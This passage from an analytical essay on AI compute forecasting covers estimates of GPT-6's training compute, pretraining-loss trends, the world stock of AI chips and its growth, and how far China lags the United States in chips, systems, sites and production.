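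The gigawatt sites arrived somewhat late. Nesov expected 500,000 of Nvidia's B200s in one system, equivalent to 1.25 million H100s, but the largest site at the end of 2025 had well under half that computing power. The record was doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At that rate, a site of the expected size would arrive in autumn 2026.

The training run fell further short of Nesov's forecast than the site did. 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026), an article on a Chinese gaming site, reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had trained GPT-6 on more than 100,000 "Grace Blackwell NVLink72" units. He must have meant chips, because 100,000 NVL72 racks would have had more computing power than all the AI chips operating in the world at the end of 2025. If the run lasted 90 days at 40% utilization, it took about 8 × 10^26 FLOP in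 16-bit arithmetic, or twice that in 8-bit. That is between a sixth and a third of Nesov's figure, mainly because OpenAI used a fifth as many chips as he had assumed.

OpenAI could have used more chips to train GPT-6. The run used the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s, a seventh of the company's fleet at the end of 2025. GPT-4.5 probably used about a third of the fleet in mid-2024, so the share fell by more than half while the fleet grew. A forecast that uses data center sites to predict models therefore has to include the share of its chips that a developer will give to one run.

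The forecast may still come true, but later than predicted. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that the next run might use 400,000 chips, which could perform 5 × 10^27 FLOP in about 145 days. But longer runs will soon stop adding to growth. Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects them to reach about nine months around 2027 and thinks runs longer than that aren't worthwhile. If training compute has been growing 4.2-fold a year, it would then grow threefold a year unless developers add chips faster.

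### The pretraining-loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published that November, contains a record that allows a more direct test. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use pretraining loss as a common measure of progress. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it. As a base model reads a text, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code, which it knows they have not seen in training.

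overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of probability, the typical chance that a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the base model's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, so nearly all of that progress must have come from post-training and from reasoning at inference. During this time, a forecaster could not have told how quickly OpenAI's products were improving from either the base model's loss or the computing used in pretraining.

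In 2026, by contrast, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began falling much faster, while their capability scores sped up far less. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 147 with o3 in April 2025 to 155 with GPT-5.2 Pro that December, or about 12 points a year. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, a rise of about 15 points a year since GPT-5.2 Pro.

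According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers suggest that the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures may arise because models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while most benchmarks reward a long chain of them. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

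Growth in training compute alone can't easily explain the sudden fall in the loss either. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so with steady growth the loss should fall gradually more slowly. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a stock of unused computing power almost at once. This is consistent with the fleet growing about 17-fold in 2024 and 2025 while the final runs grew much less. If gw is right, part of the new pace is a one-time catch-up. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the bend was an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, but Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend.

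Forecasts depend heavily on how long the new pace lasts. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Its models would reach that range from 0.76 in about half a year at the recent pace, but in about three years at the old one. There is also no tested rule for translating a loss into abilities. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

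Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured how much progress the loss does not capture. He estimated how the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, depended on the base model's loss and the release date. Among models whose base models had the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52%, with a 95% range from 35% to 75%) was independent of the base model's loss. The results were similar whether he measured the loss on code or on other text. They may not hold for the leading closed models, whose developers have much more computing power for post-training.

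### What larger runs still achieve

The other half of the progress is a good reason not to dismiss large runs. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* compares eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months in 2024, so better algorithms can explain little of the difference between them. Benchmark scores rose with pretraining compute, and GPT-4.5 did at least as well as this relationship predicts for a model trained with ten times GPT-4's compute. It disappointed only in comparison with reasoning models, which achieved more for less money.

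OpenAI's loss record supports this. By Mowshowitz's reading, GPT-4.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later, so a very large run gave OpenAI an early look at the base models of 2026. Raschka argues that post-training can only help a model use the knowledge it acquired in pretraining, so developers will keep investing in both. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a narrower claim in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning, and he publishes Anthropic's loss curve alongside OpenAI's.

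Neither curve shows how much computing each model took. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart plotted against training FLOP instead of dates, which would show whether the losses of 2026 came from larger runs or better methods. OpenAI published the size and training compute of GPT-3 in 2020 but withheld both for GPT-4, and outsiders have had to estimate its runs ever since. The leading American developers also don't publish how they divide their computing between pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments. Only OpenAI has disclosed its fleet's total power capacity over several years, so outsiders know more about the size of that fleet than about the size of any of its runs since GPT-3.

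## What can the world's total stock of AI chips predict?

Outsiders can estimate the world's stock of AI chips fairly well from chipmakers' quarterly revenue reports, even though the leading developers no longer publish the size of their training runs. The total helps estimate how large a training run could become, how long a leading developer can keep growing faster than its industry, and how many AI systems can work at the same time. It is a poor guide to how good the best model will be.

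### From revenue to chips

Chipmakers seldom disclose how many AI chips they sell. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the organization estimates sales from financial data. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI divides the revenue from AI computing hardware among chip types using what the company tells investors, then divides each chip type's revenue by an estimated average price. In the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI attributed about $23 billion to the B300 at $43,000 each, which gives 541,000 chips. Each has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so the B300 alone added about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in three months.

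Jensen Huang has given figures that can be used to check Epoch AI's estimates. He said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwell (mainly the B200 and B300), not counting China. The Blackwell figure counts dies, and each chip has two, so it means 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. If Huang's numbers are exact, Epoch AI's world total was about 5% too low at the time. Mistaking the 6 million dies for chips would have added 7.5 million H100-equivalents to the total, nearly half of all the AI computing power sold by then.

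The estimates for other companies are weaker. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI combines what Broadcom says about its revenue with a model of what a TPU costs to make. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts. It is least confident about Amazon. Most of Epoch AI's ranges for single products extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, but this matters little because the stock tripled in 2025, leaving two thirds of it less than a year old.

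The gap between chips sold and chips running matters more. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it took weeks. The full delay from sale to operation can be longer, because Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company receives the chips, for instance when it sells to a server manufacturer. If the stock of chips grew 10% a year, a six-month delay would leave only 5% of them not yet running. When the stock triples every year, the same delay leaves 42% of all chips ever sold not yet running, and a three-month delay leaves 24%. Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 therefore falls to about 16 million or 12 million in operation, depending on the delay.

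### How fast does each level grow?

The table compares growth at different levels. The supercomputer rate comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and the other main rates come from Epoch AI.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.3-fold | 2.6 years | long-run average | also 1.3-fold from the H100 to the B200 |
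| Leading AI supercomputers | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 2019 to early 2025 | faster growth in the largest site (next row) |
| Largest site | 3.3-fold | 7 months | since August 2024 | planned sites imply 2.2-fold to January 2028 |
| OpenAI's fleet | 4-fold | 6 months | 2023 to 2025 | spending on computing growing 3-fold |
| World stock | 3.3-fold | 7 months | 2022 to 2025 | quarterly sales growing 2.5-fold since 2024 |

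Price-performance grows far more slowly than anything else in the table. H100s sold for about $25,000 on average. The B200, which first shipped two years later, sold for about $37,000 and is 2.5 times as fast, so the price of an H100's worth of computing fell to $14,600 and a dollar bought 1.7 times as much. The quantities in the other rows grow faster because buyers also spend more. For example, the hardware cost of leading supercomputers rose 1.9-fold a year. Multiplied by the 1.3-fold yearly improvement in price-performance, that gives the 2.5-fold yearly growth in their speed.

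The largest site's computing power may not keep doubling every seven months. Its electrical capacity has doubled only every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. More efficient chips supplied the rest of the growth. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026, and Meta's Hyperion to hold the record in January 2028 with 3.7 million. At that rate, computing power would also double every ten months, although a site that nobody has spotted yet could beat Hyperion.

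For the world as a whole, the growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. The 3.3-fold rate, with a 90% range from 2.7 to 4.1, includes the rush to buy H100s after ChatGPT appeared. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. An older Epoch AI series that covers only Nvidia and starts in 2019 gives 2.3-fold. Epoch AI notes that signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no revenue from its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

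Both the 3.3-fold and the 2.5-fold rate come from trends in quarterly sales, which can grow at a different pace from the stock. About 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were sold that year. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as large, they will add 33 million and bring the total to 53 million. That 2.7-fold increase is close to the 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit capacity that Li measured over a recent twelve months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments to Google in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. Measured in H100-equivalents, these shipments had doubled in three months, although the number of chips rose by only about 65%.

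### AI 2027's forecast of the stock

*Compute Forecast*, a background paper for AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, projected the world stock directly, from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. The stock would grow 2.25-fold a year, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.35 and higher production a factor of 1.65.

At that pace, the stock would have been about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which matches Epoch AI's figure for chips sold. The match is partly luck, because the forecast started too high and then grew too slowly. By Epoch AI's figures, the world had bought only about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2024.

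For the end of July 2026, the forecast implies about 32 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI found that more than 60 large sites, operating or under construction, had about 12 million, or 27% of the computing power deployed worldwide, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). This would make the world total 44 million, which is too high if the 12 million includes chips that were not yet running. If the end-of-2025 total grew at a rate of 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold a year, 34 to 40 million would have been sold by the same date, with fewer in operation. The forecast was therefore about right or somewhat low. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world will have bought the forecast 100 million in the late summer of 2027, a few months early.

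### A ceiling on the largest run

No training run can use more chips than exist, and in practice a developer can get only some of them. Epoch AI has assumed that one developer can get between 10% and 40% of the existing supply. At the end of 2025, when 16 million H100-equivalents were operating, that share was 1.6 to 6.4 million. If so many chips could work together efficiently, they would perform between 5 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization, or 10 to 40 times as much as Grok 4's training run.

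The range is reasonable. OpenAI's fleet was already at the bottom of it, with 11% of the chips in operation, and Google owned about a quarter of the world's stock. But actual training runs are much smaller than a developer's fleet:

chips in the run = world stock × developer's share × share of the fleet given to the run

For GPT-6, the factors are roughly 16 million, 11% and one seventh. Multiplying them gives the 250,000 H100-equivalents estimated from Brockman's remark. That is 1.6% of the operating stock, while GPT-4.5's run used about 2% of the stock in 2024. The world's supply of chips did not directly limit either run, although it may have raised the price.

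The world's stock of chips could later limit the size of the largest training run. Suppose the hardware in that run grows 4.2-fold a year, the recent rate for training compute, while the world's stock grows 2.5-fold. The run's share of the stock then rises from 1.6% to 10% in about three and a half years and to 40% in a little over six, reaching those levels between 2029 and 2032. After that, runs can grow only as fast as the stock, unless developers train for longer or use their chips more efficiently.

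The ceiling is most useful for judging very steep trends. CSET used it to show that if training compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would soon require every AI chip in the world. Limiting the developer to 10% of those chips would have brought that date forward by only eleven months. With the slower growth of recent years, a limit of 40% instead of 10% delays the date by almost three years, so the ceiling can show that a trend must eventually end but not exactly when.

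### How much room do the leading developers have?

Until they reach such a ceiling, developers can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI's share of all computing power sold rose from about 6% at the end of 2024 to 9% a year later, or 10% to 15% of the chips in operation.

In May 2026 Epoch AI judged that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the operating stock. Its median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, published in September, add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the stock if chips take three months to install and 51% if they take six. The rest probably goes to smaller developers, companies that run openly published models, and other kinds of AI, such as systems that select videos and advertisements.

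A developer can't simply take over these chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. These companies supply OpenAI and Anthropic but also need chips for their own products. Developers can also rent from rivals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone would have enlarged Anthropic's end-of-2025 fleet by a quarter without changing the world's stock.

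Epoch AI uses an example to illustrate how long developers' computing power can grow faster than the world's total. Two developers together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own every year, while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Soon afterward they would have every chip and could grow only as fast as the total.

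The time this takes is:

years = ln(final share ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(developers' growth ÷ world growth)

In Epoch AI's example, the two developers' share of the world's stock takes 4.8 years to rise from 20% to 80%. If the world's stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, the rise takes 2.9 years when the developers still quadruple theirs annually and 7.6 years when they only triple it. Recent figures fit any of these cases. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's has been growing threefold. Chips that offer 30% more computing power for the same money would turn threefold growth in spending into almost fourfold growth in computing power, but the price of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, which cancels the gain for anyone signing a new contract.

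Once a developer can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips, it can keep quadrupling its computing power every year only if the whole industry does the same. With chips improving 1.3-fold a year, the industry would have to triple its spending annually. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Two years of tripling would raise it to about 9%, which Epoch AI thinks would be possible only if AI sped up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, growth in computing power would slow but not stop, since even constant spending would keep adding chips for years and each new generation would be better than the last.

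### How many AI workers could run at once?

Forecasts of AI's economic effects often treat a running AI system as a worker and estimate how many of them the available hardware can support:

number of workers = available FLOP/s ÷ FLOP/s needed for each worker

Sixteen million H100s have a combined peak speed of 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The table divides this stock in different ways. The middle rows use the 1.6-trillion-parameter model from earlier examples and a model a tenth its size, both generating 50 tokens per second for each worker, with the chips at 40% utilization. The last two rows use Nvidia's test results of 1.4 coding agents per H200 and 57.5 per GB300.

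| Assumption | Workers on 16 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Moravec's brain estimate, 10^14 operations per second | 160 million |
| Kurzweil's brain estimate, 2 × 10^16 | 800,000 |
| Model with 1.6 trillion parameters | 40 million |
| Model with 160 billion parameters | 400 million |
| Only H200s, at the tested rate | 22 million |
| Only GB300s, at the tested rate | 370 million |

Brain estimates are no longer necessary for this purpose, because developers can measure what a real model needs. But the number of workers depends as much on the size of the model as on the size of the stock. A model one-tenth the size allows ten times as many workers, though each may be less capable. Models that send each token to a few "experts" complicate the count, because they do less arithmetic per token but still need memory for all their parameters.

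The last two rows differ by a factor of 16 even though both fleets have the same peak speed, mostly because of memory and the connections between chips. An agent on a long task needs its own memory for what it has read and written so far. SemiAnalysis explains that long conversations can fill a chip's fast memory, and operators then have to move some data to slower storage. Artificial Analysis, which designed the test around the recorded work of real coding agents, mainly reports agents per megawatt. That unit suits forecasts for OpenAI, which discloses its power capacity but not its chips.

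*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which one fictional company runs 200,000 copies of a coding model in March 2027, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. The forecast behind the scenario measures hardware for these research agents by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed. When reading the parameters from memory takes most of the time, doubling the model's active parameters roughly halves the number of copies that can run at the same speed, and doubling the chips' bandwidth roughly doubles it.

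Bandwidth is a better basis than arithmetic for forecasting several years ahead. If capacity for agents continued to grow 4.6-fold a year and 8-bit computing capacity 2.6-fold, a count based on arithmetic alone would underestimate capacity for agents by a factor of 5.5 after three years.

### Confusing the largest run with the world's supply

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which extends Cotra's forecast, uses both the largest training run and the world's stock. The size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do, and the computing power available for running AI determines how many of those tasks it does at once. The world's hardware grows as investment rises and chips improve, and AI that automates research and production can speed up both. Davidson treats the world's AI industry as a whole, so the model leaves out how rival companies divide the chips, which determines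 how much each can grow.

Forecasters who confuse the world's total stock of AI chips with the chips available to one model can err in either direction. More often, they assume that one model could use the whole stock. For GPT-6, this would have overstated the hardware by a factor of 64. Training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, so an error of that size makes the predicted date of a milestone about three years too early, even if the estimate of the world's stock is perfect.

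The best model's abilities aren't enough to predict AI's economic effects, which also depend on how many copies of the model the available chips can run. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about a billion users and used roughly half of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents to serve them. If those chips were all H200s running agents like the ones in Nvidia's test, they could support about 1.2 million agents at once, or one for every 800 users. If they were all GB300s, they could support about 20 million, or one for every 50. Even a model able to do most office work could not have done it for everyone with so few agents.

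GPU rental prices rose in 2026, which is consistent with the shortage of capacity that Sevilla described. A forecaster who looked only at price-performance would have expected them to fall.

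## How far behind is China, counted in chips, systems, sites and stock?

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, sells a system of linked chips that does more arithmetic per second than the competing Nvidia rack. In 2026, however, Huawei will probably produce less than 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia. Both claims are about right, and people cite both when they argue about US export controls.

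| What is compared | Huawei or China | Nvidia or the United States | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best chip, 4-bit speed | Ascend 950DT: 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s | B300: 13.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 6.8-fold |
| Best chip, memory speed | 4 terabytes per second | 8 terabytes per second | 2-fold |
| Linked system of 2025, 16-bit speed | CloudMatrix 384: 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s | GB200 NVL72: about 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s | none (China leads 1.7-fold) |
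| Large site, November 2026 | Horinger: 81,000 H100-equivalents | Colossus 2: about 1.1 million | 14-fold |
| Chips made in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 4-fold |
| Computing power made in 2026 | 880,000 H100-equivalents | 23 million | 26-fold |
| Share of world computing power | about 10% | 72% | 7-fold |

### One chip

Huawei planned to release the Ascend 950DT at the end of 2026. The chip does 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, about half as many as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's chips are about four years behind. It expects the gap in 4-bit speed to reach 17.5-fold in 2027, as Nvidia moves to its Rubin generation. It doesn't expect any Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, from late 2024, before late 2028.

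The gap in memory is much smaller. Huawei's 950DT has 144 gigabytes, compared with 80 for Nvidia's H100, and its memory is slightly faster. Huawei has not published a price, but Epoch AI assumes $20,000. If that is right and a B300 costs $40,000, Nvidia's B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, but the same memory speed per dollar.

The 950DT counts as half an H100, down from 0.76 for the Ascend 910C of 2025. Part of the drop comes from the measure, because Epoch AI has to rate the 910C by its 16-bit speed. But the new chip also has about 40% less silicon for arithmetic. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the silicon for Huawei's earlier chips, and that Huawei bought it through another company to evade US sanctions. Huawei now depends much more on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer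 with a less mature process, and smaller pieces of silicon are less likely to contain a defect.

### One linked system

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of its 910C chips with optical connections, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 chips with copper. Huawei's system has five times as many chips, each about a third as fast. Patel and colleagues calculated that it has 3.6 times the memory capacity and 2.1 times the total memory speed of Nvidia's. They judged Huawei's way of linking chips arguably a generation ahead.

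The system fills sixteen racks, twelve with chips and four with switches. Rack for rack, Nvidia is therefore ahead about tenfold. CloudMatrix also draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's rack. Its peak draw is about 559 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Ascend AI chip ecosystem scales*. This matters less in China, where electricity is plentiful. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* puts electricity at $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions in 2025. At that price, the extra 420 kilowatts or so would cost about $200,000 a year, a small sum for a system with 384 AI chips.

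Chips on a fast shared connection can split a model between them without long waits, so Huawei plans much larger systems. The table uses Epoch AI's figures.

| System | Chips | Connection per chip, each direction (terabytes per second) | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | since 2025 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 | end of 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 1.1 | end of 2027 |
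| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | already shipping |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 | second half of 2026 |
| Nvidia NVL576 (Rubin Ultra) | 576 | 1.8 | 2028 |

On paper, one Atlas 950 SuperPoD equals about 4,100 H100s, or 23 of Nvidia's GB300 racks. But all the chips in Nvidia's rack, or in CloudMatrix, can exchange data at full speed at once, and the SuperPoD's 8,192 chips can't. Huawei puts 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system, and data for a distant chip has to pass through shared connections that may be congested. Each chip can send one terabyte per second into the network, but less may arrive at the other end. Models with many experts should run well on it, because their chips exchange very short messages. Nobody outside Huawei can tell how well other work would run, since the company doesn't publish the speed between distant parts of the system.

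Software is another weakness. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The delivery company Meituan has since claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, one of several claims that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If Meituan is right, large models can now be trained on Chinese hardware, though perhaps still more slowly and with more trouble than on Nvidia's.

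### One site

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the computing power of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI sites in China. The buildings in its three zones are nearly identical, but those in the northern zone had few or no cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye assumed they held no powerful AI chips. For the four finished buildings in the other two zones, they used the type, size and number of cooling units to estimate how much heat each building could shed, and so how much power its computers could draw. The total came to 286 megawatts.

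The images also suggested that three buildings were running and the fourth was not. Water vapor was visible above a cooling tower at one building, and some fans had colored ghost images around them, a sign that they were turning. The fourth building was due to start in December. Only about 76% of the racks in the area are in use, so *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI's data page for the site, puts the power of the computers in the three running buildings at 170 megawatts.

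The chips at Horinger can't be seen from above, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the models it had been selling four months earlier. This gives about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger would then have about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, with a range of 3% to 12% counting only the uncertainty about Horinger.

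A factor of 14 is 3.8 doublings. The record for the largest site has been doubling every seven months, so Horinger is a little over two years behind, compared with four years for Huawei's best chip. The two-year estimate fits the fact that American companies had clusters of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024.

Other units make Horinger look closer to the record. If Colossus 2 uses chips of the B200 and B300 class, it has about 450,000 of them, only four times as many as Horinger. Measuring by power also understates the gap, because Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, roughly twice as much as OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

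Epoch AI expects China's Horinger campus to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million, about 26 times as many. Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites that might match or slightly exceed Horinger, but none near the size of Colossus 2. An unconfirmed second phase could bring Horinger to 50 buildings.

DeepSeek is building its own site in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Together, those chips have the arithmetic speed of 80,000 H100s, no more than Horinger has now, but the memory speed of about 190,000 H100s. The site would therefore be much better at running models than at training them.

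China's largest sites are a fourteenth the size of the record, but it can still train a model close to the frontier if it dedicates one of them, such as Horinger, to the job for long enough. If all of Horinger's chips could share a job at 40% utilization, they would perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days and could match Grok 4's training run in six months. A run the size of GPT-6's would take at least nine months. These times are optimistic, given the state of Huawei's software, and the campus probably serves many customers.

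### A year's production

By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips, enough to build about 2,400 CloudMatrix systems. Together these chips have the computing power of about 690,000 H100s, less than two thirds that of Colossus 2. Every eleven days, Nvidia's production for 2026 adds as much computing power as all these Huawei chips combined.

The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic and feed it data. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before US restrictions took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make that year, Epoch AI estimates that:

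- 750,000 have slower memory that Chinese factories can already make in quantity
- 430,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM from earlier years
- 240,000 use Chinese HBM
- 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM

About 40% of the computing power therefore depends on foreign memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output in 2028 would be about 1 million H100-equivalents, which is 1% of Nvidia's output, or 3% if counted by memory speed. Even with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM, an implausible quantity worth over $40 billion, Huawei would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

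Production is the best guide to whether China can export AI hardware, and for now China can't export much. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad. A foreign government might reasonably prefer CloudMatrix to Nvidia's rack and still be unable to buy it.

### The national stock

Huawei's production accounts for only part of China's computing power, because China has other chip designers and has bought a great many chips from Nvidia. Estimates of the country's share of the world total range from about 5% to 21%.

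The latest figures come from Epoch AI, which used customs records from Taiwan, where companies package nearly all advanced AI chips. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78% of the capacity added in the first half of 2026. China has about 10% of the computing power but 18% of the chips, so the average chip in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

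Other counts cover different things. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 15% for China and 70% for the United States. It also cites a forecast by the market researcher IDC that China would have 1,037 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic by the end of 2025. That is about 1.05 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of Epoch AI's world total, so IDC probably left out many chips that Epoch AI includes. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) quotes the highest share for China, from Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who gives China 21% of "global computing capacity" and the United States 46%. Wu's figures apparently include ordinary servers as well as AI chips.

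The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States as of May 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* has data on 500 clusters, but no such dataset can include clusters that their owners keep secret, and Chinese companies have good reason for secrecy. A cluster's location also may not show who uses it. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* lists Stargate UAE, a planned cluster in Abu Dhabi, under the United Arab Emirates, although its listed user is OpenAI.

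Customs records miss chips smuggled to China because the chips appear to have gone to another country. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, thinks smuggling could explain the difference. $3 billion would buy 120,000 H100s at $25,000 each, which is more computing power than Horinger has. But these chips would change China's share of the world stock by well under one percentage point.

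### Chips that China uses but doesn't have

None of these shares includes the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the possible range at 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. Cloud companies don't publish the figure, and US rules didn't cap such rentals until late 2026. The top of the range is hard to believe, since it exceeds what the five best-equipped American developers had together at the end of 2025. But if China had 10% of the chips sold worldwide by mid-2026, or roughly 3.5 to 4 million H100-equivalents, even the bottom of the range would add almost a fifth to its total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs to require cloud companies to identify their customers if it wants to know how much China rents.

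Chinese developers can train and run models on rented chips, so China's own stock does not set an upper limit on what they can do. The stock is an even weaker guide to how many people can use Chinese models, because many of these models are free to download. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services also help them spread. Even DeepSeek generated most of its tokens on Western hardware in 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

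### Have export controls failed?

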